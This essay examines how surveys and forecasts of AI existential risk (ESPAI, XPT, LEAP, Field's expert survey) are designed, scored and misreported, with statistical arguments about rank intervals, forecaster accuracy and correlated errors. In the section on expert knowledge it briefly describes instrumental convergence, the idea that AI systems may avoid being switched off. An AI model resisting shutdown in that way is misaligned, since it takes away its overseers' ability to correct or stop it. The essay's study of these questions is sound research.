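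The range of ranks that covers 95% of the new samples is often too narrow to report as a 95% confidence interval. If two threats are equally popular in the population, one will usually lead in the survey by luck, and the new samples reproduce that lead as if it were real. Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*, using simulations based on a survey of 234 voters in Melbourne. Ranges that should have contained a party's true rank 95% of the time did so as little as 59.5% of the time. According to Hall and Miller, it can help to draw fewer questionnaires for each new sample than the original survey had, but the researcher must then decide how many to draw.

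Bazylik and colleagues propose a more reliable method for first choices, which compares two options at a time. The researcher looks only at people who chose one of the two. If both are equally popular, each of these people is like a coin toss, so it is easy to calculate how often chance alone would produce a lead as large as the one observed. The researcher sets a stricter standard when making many comparisons, because more comparisons mean more chances of a false result. If there are k threats, the possible ranks for one of them run from

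1 + (number of threats clearly ahead) to k − (number clearly behind)

In the 2012 LessWrong poll, AI came third of eight, with 160 votes to 171 for environmental collapse. Tossing a fair coin 331 times would give at least 171 heads about 29% of the time, so environmental collapse is not clearly ahead of AI. Only engineered pandemics are clearly ahead, and natural pandemics, nanotechnology and asteroids are clearly behind, so AI could rank anywhere from second to fifth. The same range applies to environmental collapse and nuclear war. The true uncertainty is greater, because the respondents were not a random sample.

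An organiser could avoid false precision by publishing all the threats that might belong in the top three. In the LessWrong poll there are five: engineered pandemics, environmental collapse, AI, nuclear war, and economic or political collapse. *csranks* (2024) describes software that calculates ranges of ranks and groups of this kind, using countries' scores as an example. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) extends methods that remain valid in small samples to more statistical models.

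Even a valid method cannot make a small survey informative. If 20 people choose either AI or nuclear war as the greatest threat, at least 15 must choose the same one for the probability of such a lead arising by chance to be below 2.5%. A result of 12 to 8 would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. These figures make no allowance for comparisons with other threats. When Bazylik and colleagues ranked parties in the seven Australian regions with the fewest respondents, between 2 and 26 in each, the ranges of possible ranks were mostly too wide to be useful. Conjecture's staff survey had 23 respondents, so a ranking of threats based on their first choices would probably have had the same problem.

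## What the results are evidence of

A published median is evidence of what respondents think and, if the sample is representative, of what their colleagues think. Researchers disagree about whether it is also evidence of how likely a disaster is. Most of this disagreement is about AI, where respondents have neither past catastrophes nor an accepted theory to draw on.

### The claim that nobody in AI is worried

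Katja Grace, who runs ESPAI, calls its numbers rough estimates in AI Impacts' FAQ and says that researchers' predictions differ so widely that the average individual prediction must be fairly inaccurate. But she argues that the survey does show that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk, contrary to what has often been said or assumed. This matters because the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured if nobody in the field were worried.

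A low response rate cannot undermine this argument. At least half of the 2,637 people who answered ESPAI's extinction questions in 2023 put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more. Over 1,300 AI researchers therefore gave that estimate, even if every non-respondent considers the idea absurd.

These researchers may not have thought hard about their answers. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, told Scientific American that he doubts most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts did not ask them to back up their predictions. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, objected that the questions invite speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Both criticisms are good reasons to distrust 5% as an estimate of the danger, but they are much weaker objections to Grace's point that many researchers do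 not rule it out.

Grace and Dietterich largely agree that the risks need more analysis. She thinks people should respond to the estimates with urgent, more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers, and he wants funding for careful assessment of each risk and benefit. Van Erven disagrees with Grace more deeply, because he thinks vague talk of extinction draws attention away from more urgent problems.

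### Probabilities and ordinary concerns

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking AI researchers for probabilities at all, because they think it treats the researchers as experts with privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. They cite research in the sociology of technology suggesting that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed. When asked to describe their main worry in their own words, most researchers named ordinary problems such as misuse, misinformation and job losses.

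Other answers in the London survey suggest that researchers are not especially gloomy. Among them, 87% said the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks, and only 9% said the risks were greater. In a separate survey of the British public, 57% said the benefits outweigh or balance the risks and 28% said the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which 41% of AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

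One respondent may write 5% after years of thought and another because it sounds suitably cautious. The median gives both answers the same weight, which is a good reason not to publish it alone. AI Impacts could learn more by also asking people how far their estimate might move if they studied the subject for a month.

But the wording of the London team's questions can also shape the answers. Respondents asked for their one main worry can't report their second or third, and those asked about the balance of risks and benefits can weigh a large benefit against a small chance of disaster. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases, and sees a 5% chance that it will end humanity, could honestly answer that the benefits outweigh the risks. The 87% may therefore include many people who would give 5% or more in ESPAI.

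O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. That may be good advice, but it does not follow from their results, because a danger can be worth preventing even if few people rank it first.

### Whether the probabilities are good enough for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore such probabilities. They don't object to forecasting as an academic exercise.

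They say a probability can be firmly based on past events or on theory. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and using physics to work out the damage. For extinction from AI there are no comparable past events, and no theory predicts whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Forecasters have only personal judgement to go on, and their judgements vary enormously. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, even after the experts had spent months studying each other's reasons.

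Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. If a government forbids companies to release powerful AI models for anyone to download, people who would have benefited can reasonably ask why, and experts' guess that the risk is 5% does little to justify the ban.

A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that everyone makes claims about the future, with or without numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a forecast. Grace similarly argues that governments are guessing at benefits and harms whether they rush a technology or regulate it. A number at least lets other people see the guess and track how it changes. For example, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late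 January and 70% on 11 February. Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine" on 9 February, and the invasion began on 24 February.

This success does not answer the main objection, because wars have many precedents and extinction from AI has none. A better argument for numbers is that they expose contradictions. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* gives a good example by accident. It describes a person who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand after such an attack. These figures cannot all be right, because the attack scenario alone contributes

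1% × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100,000

That is ten times the person's total. If the person had said only that the risk was negligible but a big cyberattack would be worrying, nobody could have found the mistake. Numbers can still be wrong even when they are consistent.

Numerical estimates are not always clear either. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

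Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be beneficial even if the risk turned out to be negligible. One reader asked whether policies should also be beneficial if the risk turned out to be high. It seems they should, since a government that distrusts every estimate has no more reason to dismiss 12% than 0.25%. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. This is a defensible political principle, but a survey can't establish it.

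Another reader pointed out that a single probability is ambiguous if it depends on what people do about the danger. The risk from a particular asteroid might be close to zero only because space agencies would deflect it, so the deflection would still be necessary. A policymaker needs to know how much an action would lower the risk. Saeri and colleagues came closer to providing this than AI Impacts did, because they asked for estimates with and without countermeasures.

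### Whether a track record can show whom to trust

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record on other questions does not justify trusting their unexplained estimate of a rare event's probability. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts from each to show with 95% confidence that the other forecaster is better. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating the probability of rare events.

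The figure of a trillion questions assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so that chance differences between the questions outweigh the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, about 80,000 are enough. If all the questions concern events with a true probability below 1%, about 800 are enough.

A simpler test needs even fewer. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% had been right every time, the probability of this would be

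0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A forecasting tournament could identify people who greatly exaggerate the probability of rare events, but it could not show that they also exaggerate the probability of extinction from AI, which might be much higher.

### The accuracy of the XPT forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 forecasting questions (counting different dates separately) had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute has checked the forecasts against them. These questions covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, climate technology and other subjects. Participants had underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the actual outcomes.

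| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also predicted that machines would remove 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters predicted 320,000, but the actual amount was about 10,000. In these examples, experts expected more technological progress than superforecasters did, which made them more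 accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants were no more accurate than two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate than the trend rule.

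The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. These results are therefore not evidence that the best forecasters are either calm or alarmed about AI.

Forecasters may still be underestimating AI progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers a LEAP survey from April and May 2026. The panel predicted how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

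### Why short-range accuracy says little about extinction

Thirty-eight questions is a small sample, and it is effectively smaller because some of the outcomes are related. The four AI results in the table, for example, all reflect the same general progress, so someone who expected AI to improve quickly would have done well on all of them.

Predicting a test score also requires different knowledge from predicting a catastrophe. A person may correctly foresee that AI will win mathematics medals and be wrong about whether people can control it. Even a perfect record can mislead, because anyone who used the rule that nothing will change to predict humanity's survival each year would be right every year before an extinction.

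Waiting until 2100 would hardly help. The XPT's AI experts gave humanity a 97% chance of avoiding extinction from AI until then, and the superforecasters gave it 99.62%. If humanity survives, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

Extinction would favour the experts by about eight to one, but nobody would be left to update a forecast.

The results of short-range forecasts can still test some of the reasons behind an estimate. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* sensibly suggests giving less weight to people who dismiss AI as hype if its progress constantly surprises them. A superforecaster who gave a low estimate because they expected AI to advance slowly now has reason to raise it, but one who expected rapid progress and reliable human control does not.

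### Whether knowledge leads to concern

Some people try to settle the disagreement by asking which side knows more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. Most of the invitees were NeurIPS authors. Respondents rated their familiarity with several AI safety ideas, including instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off.

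Field's abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that 21% knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The remaining 16% or so must have known a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

The least concerned respondents tended to know least about AI safety concepts. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the connection is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

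Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The opposite explanation fits the correlation equally well, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers and learn the vocabulary. In that case, teaching sceptics the vocabulary would probably change few of their minds.

Occupation could also produce the correlation. Field's percentages imply that 86 people stated their occupation and that eight of them were AI safety researchers, most recruited through a Cambridge fellowship in which Field also took part. Safety researchers learn these terms at work, and they strongly disagreed that people overstate the risks. If those eight scored about two standard deviations higher than everyone else on familiarity, they would create a correlation of −0.23 even with no link among the other respondents.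 Field could test this by repeating the calculation without them.

The survey included an experiment that addressed the question more directly. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of which were warnings about powerful technology and one a magazine article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments, because the reading took a few minutes and only 87 people continued past it, about 22 for each text.

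Lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. Although 63% of respondents knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 40% knew little or nothing about the theory and still thought researchers should be concerned. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine learning methods. A sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that their concern comes from not understanding how AI works.

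### How reports change the findings

The clearest example of a misreported result comes from LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute first wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of rapid AI progress. But it had asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panel members would choose that scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, describes the mistake and credits another forum member, Yarrow Bouchard, with finding it.

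The two questions sound alike but can have very different answers. Let r be the chance of rapid progress, a the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the share that will choose it if progress is slower. The expected share is then

ra + (1 − r)b

Suppose an expert answers 23% and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid. If the expert also expects 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress is not rapid, the expert's own probability of rapid progress is only about 4%. If the expert expects only 5% to choose it wrongly, that probability is about 21%. The published 23% could therefore come from people who consider rapid progress very unlikely or from people who give it about a one-in-five chance.

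It could also come from people who misread the question, which was three and a half pages long because it described each scenario in detail. At least one superforecaster said he had misread it. The institute corrected its report, but a correction can't show which question each respondent had in mind.

The institute used the complicated wording so that the forecasts could be scored. People may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger, replying for the institute, also argued that the report's five main findings each had several pieces of supporting evidence and that the mistake had no large effect on them. titotal accepts much of this but recommends also asking directly for the chance of rapid progress. In the 2026 survey, the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial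 general intelligence exists, and the median expert said 80%. That figure is a genuine probability, but it still concerns the panel's opinion and not AI itself.

Errors in reports of ESPAI are usually omissions. According to Scientific American, headlines in January 2024 were variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. They presented a median as a shared opinion and left out the disempowerment half of the question. Grace acknowledges that the shorthand "risk of extinction" can mislead, since "extinction" may make people think of different causes than "disempowerment" does.

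Researchers make similar mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI researchers estimate "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years" and cites Wikipedia among its sources. That is the mean for one of ESPAI's three versions of the question, but the figure also covers disempowerment, and the median for that version was 5%. A reader who sees 5% in one article and 14.4% in another might think researchers had become almost three times as worried, when both figures come from the same answers.

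A paper can also overstate a weak finding when citing it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) states that Field "shows that experts' disagreement on p(doom) follows partly from their varying exposure" to ideas about AI safety. But Field found only a correlation and did not ask experts for a probability of doom.

Karanam's headline about the London survey errs in the other direction, by making researchers seem unconcerned about existential risk. The mistakes tend to make the results simpler and more striking, but they do not all make AI look more dangerous. A reader should therefore find the exact question before relying on a headline figure.

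### Why many respondents may not be independent witnesses

Estimates of existential risk that agree may not be independent evidence, because some are based on others. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, note that Toby Ord relied on a survey of machine learning researchers when he estimated the risk from AI. Karger recalls that some XPT experts then based their forecasts on Ord's book. Someone who cites the researchers, Ord and the XPT as three pieces of evidence may be counting some of the same opinions three times.

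Cremer and Kemp point out that the media also repeatedly misreport Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction, although he meant it to include disasters that people survive.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of a large sample. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their average answer is only as reliable as that of this many independent people:

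n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between respondents is just 0.05, 100 of them provide about as much information as 17 independent respondents, and ESPAI's 2,778 provide about as much as 20. Inviting more people could not raise that number above 20. This limit matters only if the survey is meant to estimate the danger. It does not reduce the sample size for measuring what AI researchers believe, wherever those beliefs came from.

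Nobody knows how correlated people's errors about extinction are, because measuring those errors requires knowing the right answer. The XPT's short-range questions suggest that the correlation is not zero. Taking the median made the forecasts more accurate by cancelling out individual mistakes, but it could not correct an error that most participants shared, such as expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did.

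Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who study AI risk share errors that push their estimates up. AI researchers often enter the field because they believe AI will change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. People in the AI safety community may also give high estimates to show commitment. Shared errors could also push estimates down, for example if most researchers learned early in their careers to dismiss talk of dangerous AI as science fiction.

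Published results may make future surveys less independent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect later forecasters to start from the XPT's medians and adjust them slightly, which would narrow the range of answers without any new evidence. Copying from an earlier round cannot explain the median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes in the 2016 ESPAI, because that was the first round. By 2023, many respondents could have seen that number in the news.

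An organiser could measure part of the effect of copying by asking people, after they have answered, which earlier estimates they remember seeing. If the answers from people who remember none have a similar median but a much wider range, some of the agreement among the others probably comes from copying.
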